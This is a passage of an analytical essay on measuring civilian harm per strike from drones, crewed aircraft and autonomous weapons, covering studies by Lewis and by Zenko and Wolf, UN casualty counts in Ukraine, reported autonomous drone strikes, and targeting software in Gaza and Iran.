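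Neither argument includes an estimate of how many strikes were additional. One clue is whether strikes by other weapons fell over the same period. According to figures that Barela and Plaw discuss, strikes by international forces in Afghanistan fell from 1,136 in 2014 to 411 in 2015, while the share carried out by drones rose to 56%. This looks more like drones replacing other strikes than adding to them. But most foreign combat troops had left by the end of 2014, so there were fewer of them to support, and nobody knows how many strikes crewed aircraft would have made in 2015 without drones.

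### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

The best-known comparison of harm per strike is a classified study that Larry Lewis, who co-wrote *Rethinking the Drone War*, did for the American military's Joint Staff. It covered air operations in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011, when both crewed aircraft and drones were fighting there. The military published only an executive summary. Geographical Imaginations quotes its main finding that drone strikes caused close to the same number of civilian casualties "per incident" as crewed aircraft but were "an order of magnitude more likely" to cause them "per engagement".

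The two halves of that sentence are consistent because they use different units. Lewis explained to the blog that an engagement is a use of force against a target. An incident is an engagement that harms civilians. Casualties per incident are therefore the third number in the formula, and the chance of harm per engagement is the second. Drone strikes that harmed civilians caused about as many civilian casualties each as crewed strikes that did, but drone strikes were about ten times as likely to harm civilians.

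| Invented figures | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 940 | 60 |
| Chance of civilian harm | 1% | 10% |
| Incidents | 9.4 | 6 |
| Casualties per incident | 4 | 4 |
| Casualties per engagement | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Total casualties | 38 | 24 |

Defenders of drones could cite the equal casualties per incident, while critics could cite the tenfold difference per engagement. The blog cites a Guardian report that drone strikes caused "10 times more civilian casualties" than strikes by crewed jets, which sounds like a comparison of total casualties. Lewis warned that the finding does not mean drones caused more casualties overall, because drones and crewed aircraft had very different numbers of engagements.

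Drones accounted for only 5–6% of weapon releases by aircraft in Afghanistan in that period. If their share of engagements was similar and their risk per engagement was ten times that of other aircraft, they would have caused 34–39% of the incidents.

Without the classified data, outsiders can't check much of this. They don't know how many engagements or incidents Lewis counted, or whether drones and jets attacked similar targets. Since drones fired so few of the weapons, the drone rate may depend on a small number of bad strikes. Lewis also warned against assuming that the same rate would hold elsewhere or at other times.

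Lewis does not think the aircraft alone explain the gap. *Rethinking the Drone War* attributes civilian casualties from drone strikes to several recurring problems. Drone operators and imagery analysts had too little training in telling civilians from fighters and in waiting before firing. Decision-makers were spread over several places, so often someone did not pass on a fact that would have stopped the strike. Crews also had a poor view of the area around the target. To protect bystanders, they tended to use small weapons. When these didn't kill the target at once, crews fired again, sometimes after other civilians had come to help.

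The small weapon in that last case may reduce the harm from each shot but increase the harm from the attack as a whole. An analyst who counted each shot separately would record two strikes with modest casualties, while one who counted the whole attack would record a single strike with higher casualties.

Some evidence supports Lewis's view that procedures matter more than the aircraft. *Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, a summary of an earlier report Lewis wrote for the research organisation CNA, notes that drone strikes in Pakistan were more likely to harm civilians than drone strikes by military forces in Afghanistan, though the two campaigns differed in important ways. Just Security adds that averages over several years hide changes over time. In 2013 civilian deaths from drones were close to zero in Pakistan, while in Afghanistan they had reportedly risen by 300%.

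Others think the technology itself has some effect. In a comment quoted by Geographical Imaginations, Mark Gubrud argues that drones carry the same targeting equipment and guided weapons as crewed aircraft, but that their pictures reach the crew through a satellite link with limited capacity and a delay. He says this can make it harder to call off a strike at the last moment. Better training would not remove the delay.

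Even a record that names the aircraft that fired may not show which crew misidentified the target. In February 2010 the crew of a Predator drone watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province for three and a half hours. Imagery analysts in Florida reported seeing children. The crew, in Nevada, called them teenagers and later "military-aged males", and told the troops on the ground that the analysts had seen two weapons, although the analysts had not reported this. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed between 15 and 21 civilians. A researcher who sorted strikes by the aircraft that fired would attribute these deaths to crewed helicopters, although a drone crew made the mistaken identification.

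### Bombs counted as strikes

Zenko and Wolf later reached a much higher figure than Lewis's. Their 2016 comparison, *Are Drones More Precise Than Manned Aircraft?*, concluded that drone strikes were "roughly thirty times" more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft. Their article in the magazine Foreign Policy put the figure at 35. They compared drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia since 2009 with the crewed aircraft campaigns in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

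The South China Morning Post's *No, President Obama, drones kill more civilians than pilots do*, which reprints part of the article, reports that 41,697 airstrikes in Iraq and Syria had killed about 577 civilians, or one for every 72 bombs. In Afghanistan, 24,848 bombs had killed 1,214 civilians, or one for every 21. Barela and Plaw give the drone figure as one civilian for every 1.6 strikes. Drone strikes therefore look about 45 times as deadly to civilians as the bombing in Iraq and Syria, but only 13 times as deadly as the bombing in Afghanistan.

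The largest flaw in the arithmetic is that Zenko and Wolf compare bombs with drone strikes. Barela and Plaw found that Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths from airstrikes, listed 44,402 bombs and missiles in 12,896 strikes in Iraq and Syria, or about 3.4 per strike. A drone strike often involves several missiles too, but Zenko and Wolf counted each one as a single strike.

They also treated the official figures unevenly. For Iraq and Syria, they averaged Airwars' count of 1,118 civilian deaths with the Pentagon's count of 35, nearly halving Airwars' figure. For drones, they used only independent databases, because the government had not yet published a count. They also compared less than two years of bombing in Iraq and Syria with more than seven years of drone strikes, which included the early years, when most of the civilian deaths from drones occurred.

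| Comparison with Iraq and Syria | Per civilian killed there | Drone strikes per civilian killed | Drones' apparent risk, compared with crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenko and Wolf's figures | 72 bombs | 1.6 | 45 times |
| Count strikes instead of bombs | 21 strikes | 1.6 | 13 times |
| Also leave out the Pentagon's count | 11 strikes | 1.6 | 7 times |
| Also use the same period, August 2014 to June 2016 | 10 strikes | 15 | 0.7 times |

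The last row reverses the result. Barela and Plaw describe the rate as 33% higher in Iraq and Syria, but their figures of 0.099 and 0.067 deaths per strike make it nearly 50% higher, which means the drone rate is about a third lower. This result is fragile too, because it depends on about 130 drone strikes and nine deaths. Four or five more deaths, which a single bad strike could easily cause, would have made the two rates equal.

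Barela and Plaw call the data too sparse and unreliable for any firm conclusion, including that drones are more precise. Zenko and Wolf also say that none of their sources is wholly reliable. Some deaths attributed to drones may have been caused by other weapons. In 2009 a cruise missile launched from a ship reportedly killed 41 civilians in Yemen, and anyone who treats the whole campaign as a drone campaign may count them.

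Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, raised a more basic objection at Duck of Minerva. Zenko and Wolf compared drones outside battlefields with crewed aircraft on battlefields, so the gap could come from the places rather than the aircraft. Fighters massed on a front line are easier targets than a militant in a family house. Barela and Plaw add in Just Security that some campaigns may have had more valuable targets, for which commanders accept more civilian deaths. Lewis's study avoids part of this problem by comparing both kinds of aircraft in one country, which is one reason to take it more seriously than the thirtyfold figure.

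Barela and Plaw also compare strikes within Afghanistan, but their comparison has a different weakness. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, drones carried out 91 of the 135 reported American strikes there in 2015 and killed at least 14 of the 60 civilians who died. (Barela and Plaw give the drones' share of deaths as 30%, but 14 out of 60 is 23%.) On these figures, crewed aircraft killed about one civilian per strike, and drones killed about one in every six or seven strikes.

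But in October 2015 a crewed gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. If the Bureau's total includes all of them, the other 43 crewed strikes killed four civilians, or 0.09 per strike, compared with 0.15 for drones, so leaving out this one attack reverses the comparison. The hospital deaths belong in any account of the harm done, but one year of strikes is too short to show how often either kind of aircraft causes such a disaster.

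Zenko later repeated the comparison in *U.S. Airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, Versus Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, using only American government figures. By then the government had said that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, or about 0.19 per strike. It put civilian deaths from 12,354 strikes in Iraq and Syria at 119, or about 0.01 per strike. This version compares strikes with strikes, and the rate outside areas of active hostilities is still about twenty times as high.

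The government missed a far larger share of deaths in Iraq and Syria than in the drone campaigns. Barela and Plaw noted that its count for Iraq and Syria in mid-2016 was about one thirty-fourth of Airwars' count, while its count for the drone campaigns was between a quarter and a half of the independent ones. Unequal undercounting could therefore produce much of the gap between the two kinds of aircraft even if they were equally safe. Zenko didn't believe the official figure for Iraq and Syria either.

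What counts as one strike also varies. The American command in the Middle East defined a strike as one or more attacks in roughly the same place that together produce a single effect. In November 2015, attack jets destroyed 283 Islamic State oil trucks in a series of passes that counted as one strike. Counting each pass or truck as a strike would have given many more strikes and a lower rate of harm per strike for the same events.

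### Attacking everything the law allows

Law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue in *Programmed to Obey* (2025) that autonomous weapons could increase total harm even if every attack is lawful. The law of war allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. For example, a sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing clothes by a river may lawfully shoot him or choose not to. Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could be more precise than people, but object that these weapons would systematically use as much force as the law permits because they lack the human capacity to choose to use less.

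Whether a machine would do this depends on its instructions. A force could program a weapon to hold fire in some cases where an attack would be legal, for example by ignoring soldiers who are alone and far from the front. Such a weapon would show more restraint than a tired or angry soldier. But its designers would have to think of each case beforehand, whereas the sniper can decide on the spot.

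*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) applies a related argument to decision-support systems such as Lavender. Armies have never attacked everything they lawfully could, sometimes for moral or political reasons, but often because they couldn't find enough targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and software that could produce 50 a day. With that software, a force could come much closer to the legal limit without breaking any rule.

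Fifty targets a day is 18,250 a year, more than 180 times as many. If the force attacked them all, harm per strike would have to fall by a factor of more than 180 to keep total harm the same. In the invented example, the new weapon reduced harm per strike by a factor of less than seven. The proportionality rule offers little protection against this kind of increase in total harm because it applies to each attack separately, and harm can add up over thousands of attacks that each pass the test.

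A longer list of targets doesn't automatically lead to more strikes, however. An air force also needs bombs, aircraft and crews, and if it was already using all of them, the software can only change which targets it attacks. Decision-support software and autonomous weapons could reinforce each other, because software can remove the shortage of targets and cheap drones that need no pilot can remove the shortage of aircraft and crews. People who must approve each target may still limit the number of strikes. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from software than when it came from intelligence officers, although giving them more detail removed the difference.

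Shereshevsky says that the argument about restraint is theoretical and has no empirical support. He also does not claim that the software has caused more destruction in the wars where armies have used it. He leaves open whether, without it, states fighting a bitter urban war would destroy less or would pursue as many targets as their staff could find.

The history of bombing supports the reply that a determined force does not need software. In the Second World War, air forces flattened large parts of German and Japanese cities by attacking whole districts, which did not require a list of separate targets. Additional Protocol I has since prohibited treating separate military targets in a town as a single target. A force that ignores this rule can still destroy a city without software, but a force that wants to obey it needs many individual targets, which software can supply. The restraint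 argument is therefore more convincing for armies that try to stay within the law, and a court would probably not punish the harm it predicts.

Shereshevsky suggests tightening the proportionality rule for strikes that rely on such software. States could presume a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number, or permit these strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and that a defender might respond by hiding more fighters among civilians. A fixed threshold would limit the expected harm of each strike but not the number of strikes, so total harm could still rise.

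### Which counts current wars provide

Calculating harm per use requires a count of uses. Armies may count sorties (flights by single aircraft), munitions (the bombs, missiles and shells they use) or engagements. Suppose a jet drops two bombs on a truck depot and kills five civilians, while 50 small explosive drones attacking the same depot in one engagement also kill five. The harm per engagement is the same, but the jet killed 2.5 civilians per munition and the drones 0.1, so the drones look 25 times safer. Counting sorties would not solve the problem, because each of these drones is both an aircraft and a munition.

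Harm from weapons that search for their own targets can also be measured per launch or per attack. If 100 drones search an area, 80 find nothing to attack and the other 20 kill two civilians, there are 0.02 civilian deaths per launch but 0.1 per attack. A commander deciding whether to release the drones needs the rate per launch, while a researcher studying how well the drones choose targets needs the rate per attack and also needs to know what the 80 that didn't attack passed over.

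In Ukraine, the most regular published counts are of munitions. The Ukrainian air force reports how many long-range drones and missiles Russia launches and how many Ukraine intercepts, and the General Staff gives daily figures for Russian glide bombs and short-range explosive drones. Researchers can compare these figures with the UN's monthly counts of civilian casualties by weapon, but the Ukrainian figures depend on what Ukraine detects. Russia's launches also include decoys, many of them without a warhead, so there are fewer casualties per launch than per armed drone.

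Ukrainian commanders also announce totals for their own drones, mostly to report their success against Russian forces. The civilian casualties from these drones are largely in Russia or in territory it occupies, where UN monitors can't work freely. Russia's defence ministry reports the Ukrainian drones it says it shot down, but not those that got through and could have hurt someone.

Israel has occasionally announced how many targets it has struck in Gaza, but it publishes no regular count of sorties, munitions or engagements. A target may be one person or a large building, and may take one bomb or several, so dividing the death toll by the number of targets gives only a rough average of deaths per strike. Better figures exist for the American campaigns of 2009 to 2016, because the air force published monthly counts of the weapons it released.

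## What conflict records say about autonomy

Even with a full count of attacks and casualties, a researcher can't measure the effect of autonomy without knowing which attacks were autonomous. Suppose drones carry out 1,000 attacks and cause 100 civilian casualties, and software chooses the target in 50 of the attacks. If nobody knows which 50, those attacks may have caused anywhere from none to all of the casualties, or 0 to 2 per attack. The average for all the drones is 0.1 per attack in every case.

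Casualty records from current wars usually give a class of weapon, such as "short-range drone" or "airstrike", but they do not show whether a person or software picked the target.

### How the UN verifies a casualty in Ukraine

The most careful record of civilian harm from drones comes from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, part of the UN human rights office (OHCHR). The mission keeps a record for each person killed or injured and adds these up to get its totals. OHCHR's *Ukraine* (2022), a casualty update from the first summer of the invasion, lists the sources for these records, including photographs and video, forensic reports, court documents, hospital data and public statements by armed forces. Staff check each source against others and count a casualty once they have "reasonable grounds to believe" the account, a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require.

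Deaths take time to verify, so the counts tend to rise after they are first published. UN News' *Ukraine civilian casualty toll in May highest in four years* (2026) reported 274 deaths for May 2026. A month later, OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026) put the figure for May at 282.

The mission then sorts casualties by weapon, with separate categories in its monthly updates for long-range missiles and drones, aerial bombs, short-range drones, artillery and rocket systems, and mines together with explosive remnants. For its bulletin on short-range drones, *Deadly Drones* (2025), staff visited frontline towns, interviewed survivors, witnesses, doctors and local officials, and worked out where more than 100 Russian drone videos were filmed. *Killzone* (2025), by Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, relies on similar evidence, including 39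 interviews with survivors and witnesses along the lower Dnipro river.

Witness and medical evidence is good for distinguishing drone strikes from shelling. A man who watched a drone follow his car and drop a grenade on it knows that a drone attacked him, but he can't see whether a pilot or software was steering it. The surgeon who removes the fragments can't tell either.

The mission also assumes human control in its definitions. *Deadly Drones* describes short-range drones as "remote-controlled", although it acknowledges in a footnote that some follow pre-programmed routes by satellite navigation and carry no camera. The monthly updates have no separate category for small drones that choose their own targets, so a death caused by one would most likely be counted among those caused by piloted drones.

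The totals are minimums, mainly because monitors can't reach many of the places where people die. The United Nations' *Guidance on Casualty Recording* lists limited site access as a common difficulty, and in Ukraine access is limited mostly on the Russian-occupied side of the front. For October 2026, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified 12 deaths and 18 injuries in Russian-occupied territory. Russian authorities reported at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries there, about 13 times as many casualties as the mission verified. They reported another 59 deaths and 402 injuries inside Russia. The mission could not check most of these claims, and Russian statements do not consistently separate casualties by weapon.

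*The drone sees its target* (2026), a review of the UN monitoring mission's July update by the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, reports that public information from occupied areas is becoming scarcer and that the mission thinks the true toll could be significantly higher. Harm from Ukrainian weapons falls mostly in areas that monitors can't visit, so if Ukraine used autonomous drones widely and Russia did not, the UN record would miss most of the drones' effects on civilians.

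### The drone series

The mission's count of casualties from short-range drones, which is a minimum, has risen steeply. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from its fact sheet *Four years since the full‑scale invasion of Ukraine* (2026), and those for the first halves of 2025 and 2026 come from *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (Farge, 2026). The shares in the table are calculated using the mission's totals for all weapons.

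| Period | Killed by short-range drones | Injured by short-range drones | Share of all civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 16% |
| 2025 | 580 | 3,295 | 26% |
| January to June 2025 | 218 | 1,511 | 25% |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 30% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 27% |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 19% |

The number of casualties from these drones can rise while their share of all casualties falls. July 2026 was the worst month of the war for casualties from these drones, with 21% more than in June, but their share fell from 30% to 27% because casualties from airstrikes more than doubled. By October, the number had fallen to 45% below July's, and long-range missiles and drones caused more than half of all casualties that month. The local ceasefire in part of the Kherson region, where small drones had caused much of the harm, may explain some of the drop.

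This series contains no evidence that autonomy has increased civilian harm, and such an effect would be hard to detect in it. Suppose 1% of the drone attacks in early 2026 were autonomous and each harmed three times as many civilians as a piloted attack. Total casualties would then be only 2% higher than with pilots alone, which would be undetectable among monthly swings of 20% or more. For autonomous attacks at that frequency to have caused the whole 65% rise between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, each would have had to harm about 66 times as many civilians as a piloted one.

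There are more ordinary explanations. According to *Deadly Drones*, the drones' range grew from about 10 to about 30 kilometres in the year to spring 2025, which brought many more towns within reach. Production has also clearly grown on both sides, giving both armies far more drones. Ukraine's defence ministry bought thousands of first-person-view drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. Comparable Russian figures would be more useful, since Russian forces caused most of the casualties in the series.

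### What the pilots did

*Deadly Drones* covers the war up to April 2025, by which time the mission had verified 395 deaths and 2,635 injuries from short-range drones. It attributes 89% of these casualties to Russian attacks on territory held by the Ukrainian government. The other 11%, 61 deaths and 282 injuries, occurred in occupied territory. The mission had poor access there, so the true share is probably higher, though nobody knows by how much.

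The bulletin is also the best evidence that people watching live video chose to attack civilians. Drones hit civilian cars and buses in at least 237 attacks that caused casualties, and ambulances or rescue workers on at least 29 occasions. Footage showed pilots scanning a wide area and then following a moving car clearly visible on the screen. In Kherson, pilots followed buses on their regular routes and dropped munitions through their roof ventilation hatches. When a 68-year-old man noticed a drone behind his car, he got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his empty hands. The pilot dropped a munition on him. Some pilots attacked wounded people a second time.

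The mission concluded that some operators appeared to have targeted civilians deliberately. It found the pattern of attacks in areas such as Kherson consistent with a policy of attacking any person or vehicle there. Russian social media channels had announced that any moving vehicle in certain "red zones" was a legitimate target, but the mission couldn't establish who ran the channels or whether they spoke for the army. Farge reports that both sides deny targeting civilians.

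Pro-Russian channels chose which videos to post, so the videos can show that pilots attacked people who were plainly civilians, but not how often pilots recognised a civilian and did not attack. No footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory or Russia was public, so the mission could not examine Ukrainian pilots' decisions in the same way. It did verify attacks on cars, buses and ambulances in occupied towns.

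One statistic in the bulletin is weaker evidence than the footage. Men made up about two thirds of the casualties from short-range drones, compared with 50–55% of those from other weapons in the Kherson region. The mission suggests that pilots may have assumed men were soldiers. In one case, a drone killed a 71-year-old man in the street, and the video appeared online as the killing of a Ukrainian soldier. But small drones mostly hit people on the road or outdoors, while shells and bombs also hit people at home. If more men than women were outdoors, the same difference would appear even if pilots made no such assumption.

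Any comparison of autonomous and piloted drones in Ukraine will use these pilots as the baseline. A drone that attacked only tanks would look very safe beside them, while one programmed to attack every moving vehicle would do what some of them were already doing. The mission could judge the pilots' intentions because the drones' cameras sent the pilots images that somebody kept. A drone with no link to its operator would send back no such images.

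### Weapons in Ukraine that find their own targets

The UN's figures already include one kind of autonomous weapon, the landmine. Mines and explosive remnants killed 483 civilians and injured 1,196 between February 2022 and early 2026, according to the UN mission's fact sheet. That count also includes casualties from shells that failed to explode on impact, which are defective weapons rather than autonomous ones. During the October ceasefire in the Kherson region, the mission recorded no casualties from attacks but continued to record casualties from mines, which can injure people without anyone deciding to break the ceasefire.

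Drones now lay some of these mines. At least three civilians died in a yard in the Kharkiv region on 9 March 2025 when a mine scattered by a drone exploded. A record that allows only one weapon class could list those deaths under drones or under mines, and that choice would determine whether they counted as deaths caused by an autonomous weapon.

There is much less evidence on drones that search for targets with a camera, and searching for the word "autonomous" is a poor way to find it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that Ukraine has no formal definition of autonomy and that its military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems". A researcher who searched Ukrainian reports for the word would therefore collect reports of thousands of piloted flights.

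Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that until recently the armies used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. A pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that the targeting software of this kind his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly when a vehicle was driving over rough ground.

Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian forces intercepted near Pokrovsk, as able to select targets and coordinate with dozens of other drones. The report doesn't include a strike in which a V2U chose its own target.

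Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers a report, published on 10 June 2026, that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The drones were reportedly switched to a "Terminator mode" during a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. The journal treats the report as unconfirmed. In Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), an industry figure named Kokhanovskyy said that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed".

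If that is accurate, the drones sent back no picture of the people they attacked. Any account of who died would have to come from another observer, such as a second drone or soldiers who later reached the site. Like the record of a ship's gun, the test is also a poor guide to civilian harm, because there may have been only soldiers left on that stretch of front.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

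The best-documented case of civilian deaths happened on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya, a small Russian drone shaped like a model aeroplane, flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) cites Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that software would then have picked the exact target, most likely a propane tank.

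Several outlets repeated the story, and the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) calls it one of the first confirmed cases of its kind. That entry, in the OECD's database of AI incidents, is an AI-generated summary of press coverage. It and the summaries in Meduza and in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) all rely on the one newspaper investigation, and none adds independent confirmation.

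The evidence that nobody was flying the drone is fairly strong. The wreckage had a camera but no antenna, and the drone came in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Pilots steer some drones through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio, but those drones carry a spool of cable that investigators would probably notice.

The lack of a pilot does not show that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to coordinates entered before launch. The Nvidia minicomputer in the drones does not show it by itself either, though Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper it was the "best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The same computer could keep a drone on course by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and Ukrainian officials say this one did that too. The code is better evidence, because the computer was not encrypted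 and the officials say they could read which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

That interpretation comes from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the model from the pictures. Meduza points out that the pictures did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

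The drone therefore probably carried software for choosing its own target. It is less clear whether that software caused the deaths, because the drone hit a wall on the way, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have made the same navigation error and killed the same people. People had also chosen to send it to a civilian petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say Russia has used pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres as targets in its trials of these drones. If a pilot with the same orders had flown the drone, the three people might still have died.

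No one has yet reliably tied a civilian death in Ukraine to a drone's own choice of target. The Zaporizhzhia case comes closest, though there may be others that nobody has examined as carefully. Ukraine says that Russia has tested these drones in the city since May, but there is no public count of how many it launched or what they hit. If the UN mission classed the Molniya as a short-range drone, the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia are among the 111 in its July total, along with people killed by piloted drones.

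Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza adds that nobody had reported any deaths from attacks in these tests. Crimea is under Russian occupation, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that nobody died.

### Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

In Gaza, the Israeli military uses software much earlier in an attack, before a crew has its orders. Its Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from journalists. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. It also reported that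 officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

The Israeli military had described the Gospel in late 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly, but it rejected the account of Lavender. It said that it used no AI system to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

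Public evidence can't settle this disagreement. The 37,000 figure counts names, and it doesn't show how many of those people the air force attacked, or how many it would have attacked without the software. The officers' descriptions of the approval process are valuable because they took part in it, but six accounts can't establish how long the average check lasted across thousands of strikes. Human Rights Watch has concluded that four of Israel's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which gives reason to expect mistakes but doesn't show how many occurred.

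The records of individual strikes come from outside the military. Airwars' *Methodology note* explains how the group records incidents of civilian harm from explosive weapons in Gaza. An entry can describe a house bombed on a particular night and the family who died there, but witnesses could not know why the house was on a target list. The Lavender software may have rated a man who lived there, an informant may have named him, or an analyst may have followed his phone. More than one of these could be true, since the software works from intelligence that people and sensors have already collected. Even the military's own files might therefore not clearly separate the strikes that came from software from those that didn't.

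The same gap appears in the American-led campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Human Rights Watch, citing reports, writes that US forces used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help choose munitions for them. Shereshevsky mentions reports that such systems also played a central role in Israel's operations against Iran.

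The American military has said it used AI to identify potential targets and speed up decisions, and senior officials credited the technology with much of the campaign's pace and scale. The Defense Department's figures show a surge in use of the system over the same period. Some critics said reliance on AI caused targeting errors and civilian casualties.

Neither side of that argument has published evidence that would support its position. Officials have an interest in crediting a system they bought, and we would expect use to surge during a war even if the software changed nothing, because staff have more targets to process. The usage figures measure activity on a computer system rather than strikes, so dividing civilian deaths by them wouldn't give a rate of harm per strike. An error in a strike that software proposed may have come from an old map or a bad photograph that would have misled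 a human analyst too. To determine whether the software was at fault, a researcher would need to know what it recommended for each strike, what the staff changed, and what the bomb hit.

Armies have reasons not to release such a record. It would reveal informants, intercepted phones and the limits of their surveillance, and prosecutors could use it. Human Rights Watch adds that suppliers treat parts of these systems as trade secrets, and that some of the documentation may not exist. Staff under time pressure may record that they approved a target but not why. The organisation also warns that later reports may not show errors in the software's inferences, so even an honestly kept record could contain the wrong explanation.

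### Libya in 2020

The uncertainty about Ukraine's drones has a precedent in Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting there a year earlier, when forces of the Government of National Accord drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. It also said these weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

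News outlets soon reported the first killing by an autonomous robot, but the panel had not attributed any particular death to a Kargu-2 acting alone. It described significant casualties among the retreating forces and didn't explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's and STM's accounts could both be partly right if the drone had the capability and the Libyan crews never used it.

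The Libya case remains unresolved. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on many autonomous weapons, still writes that forces there "reportedly" used the Kargu-2. Small Wars Journal describes the Chasiv Yar test as potentially the first publicly reported use of autonomous weapons against people in combat, although reports from Libya had appeared five years earlier.

Wreckage could show that a Kargu-2 was present, and the computer from the Zaporizhzhia drone shows what that drone might have been able to do. No log emerged in either place to show what the camera detected in the minute before the explosion, the software's confidence level, or whether anyone could still have intervened.

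### What a usable record would hold

A researcher would need at least five pieces of information about every attack. Existing records provide them unevenly.

| Field | What it should say | Small-drone attack in Kherson | Petrol station in Zaporizhzhia | House bombed in Gaza |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Whether a person or software chose the target, and when a person last had control | Presumed piloted, sometimes confirmed by footage | Probably software, within a place that people chose | Crew or pilot attacked an assigned target |
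| Human approval | Who approved the attack, how long they took and what they were shown | Sometimes inferred from footage | Before launch only | Not public |
| Target type | What the attacker meant to hit, and what the weapon hit | Usually only what it hit | Propane tank intended, wall hit | Usually only what it hit |
| Munition | Model, size and number used | Class of weapon | Molniya drone | Sometimes identified from fragments |
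| Outcome | Civilians and soldiers killed or injured, including attacks that harmed nobody | Civilians | Three civilians killed | Names of the dead, with disputed status |

The mode in a conflict record has to describe the attack, not the model of drone, because a drone that can search on its own may still be flown by a pilot. Recording the time of the last human input would help show whether the software followed a truck the pilot had marked or switched to another.

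Records should show how a person reviewed a target as well as whether they approved it. Otherwise, an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name and one who spent an hour on the photographs would both appear as "human approved", and a study of whether human checks reduce harm would need to distinguish them. For decision-support systems, the record should also show whether the software proposed the target or only added information to one that staff already had, and which proposals people rejected.

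If records listed both the intended target and the object hit, researchers could tell misidentified civilians from bystanders. Also listing the munition would help them judge whether a smaller charge might have spared the bystanders.

The outcomes measured must include attacks that harmed no civilians and searches that ended without an attack, neither of which appears in a casualty archive.

Only the armed forces hold most of the information about weapons' autonomy, and some of it is easily lost. A drone that attacks without a data link usually destroys its memory when it explodes. Its operators could still save its settings before launch, including the search area, the time limit and the list of objects it may attack. They could also send a second drone to film the result.

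Monitors could improve their own records without waiting for the armies. The UN mission could add a field for the mode of attack with "unknown" as a separate value, so that a missing answer is not mistaken for evidence of a human pilot. Investigators could also note whether the wreckage had an antenna, a cable spool or an onboard computer. Most entries would probably still be "unknown", but researchers could then see how many there were and where the number was growing.

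## Separating the weapon from the rules for its use

Suppose an army kept the records that are missing today, and they showed that autonomous weapons harmed civilians in a larger share of their attacks than piloted drones did. The software might be worse than the drone pilots at choosing targets, but the army might also have sent the autonomous weapons into villages and the piloted drones over open fields, or told the crews launching the autonomous weapons to worry less about civilians.

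A confounder is something that affects both which weapon an army uses and how much harm follows. One example is the kind of target, since a crew can often hit a truck on an empty road without hurting anyone else, but can rarely do so when the target is a man asleep in his family's house. Terrain is another. The two sides in a war often differ in both their weapons and their care for civilians, so a difference in harm may come from how careful each army is rather than from its weapons.

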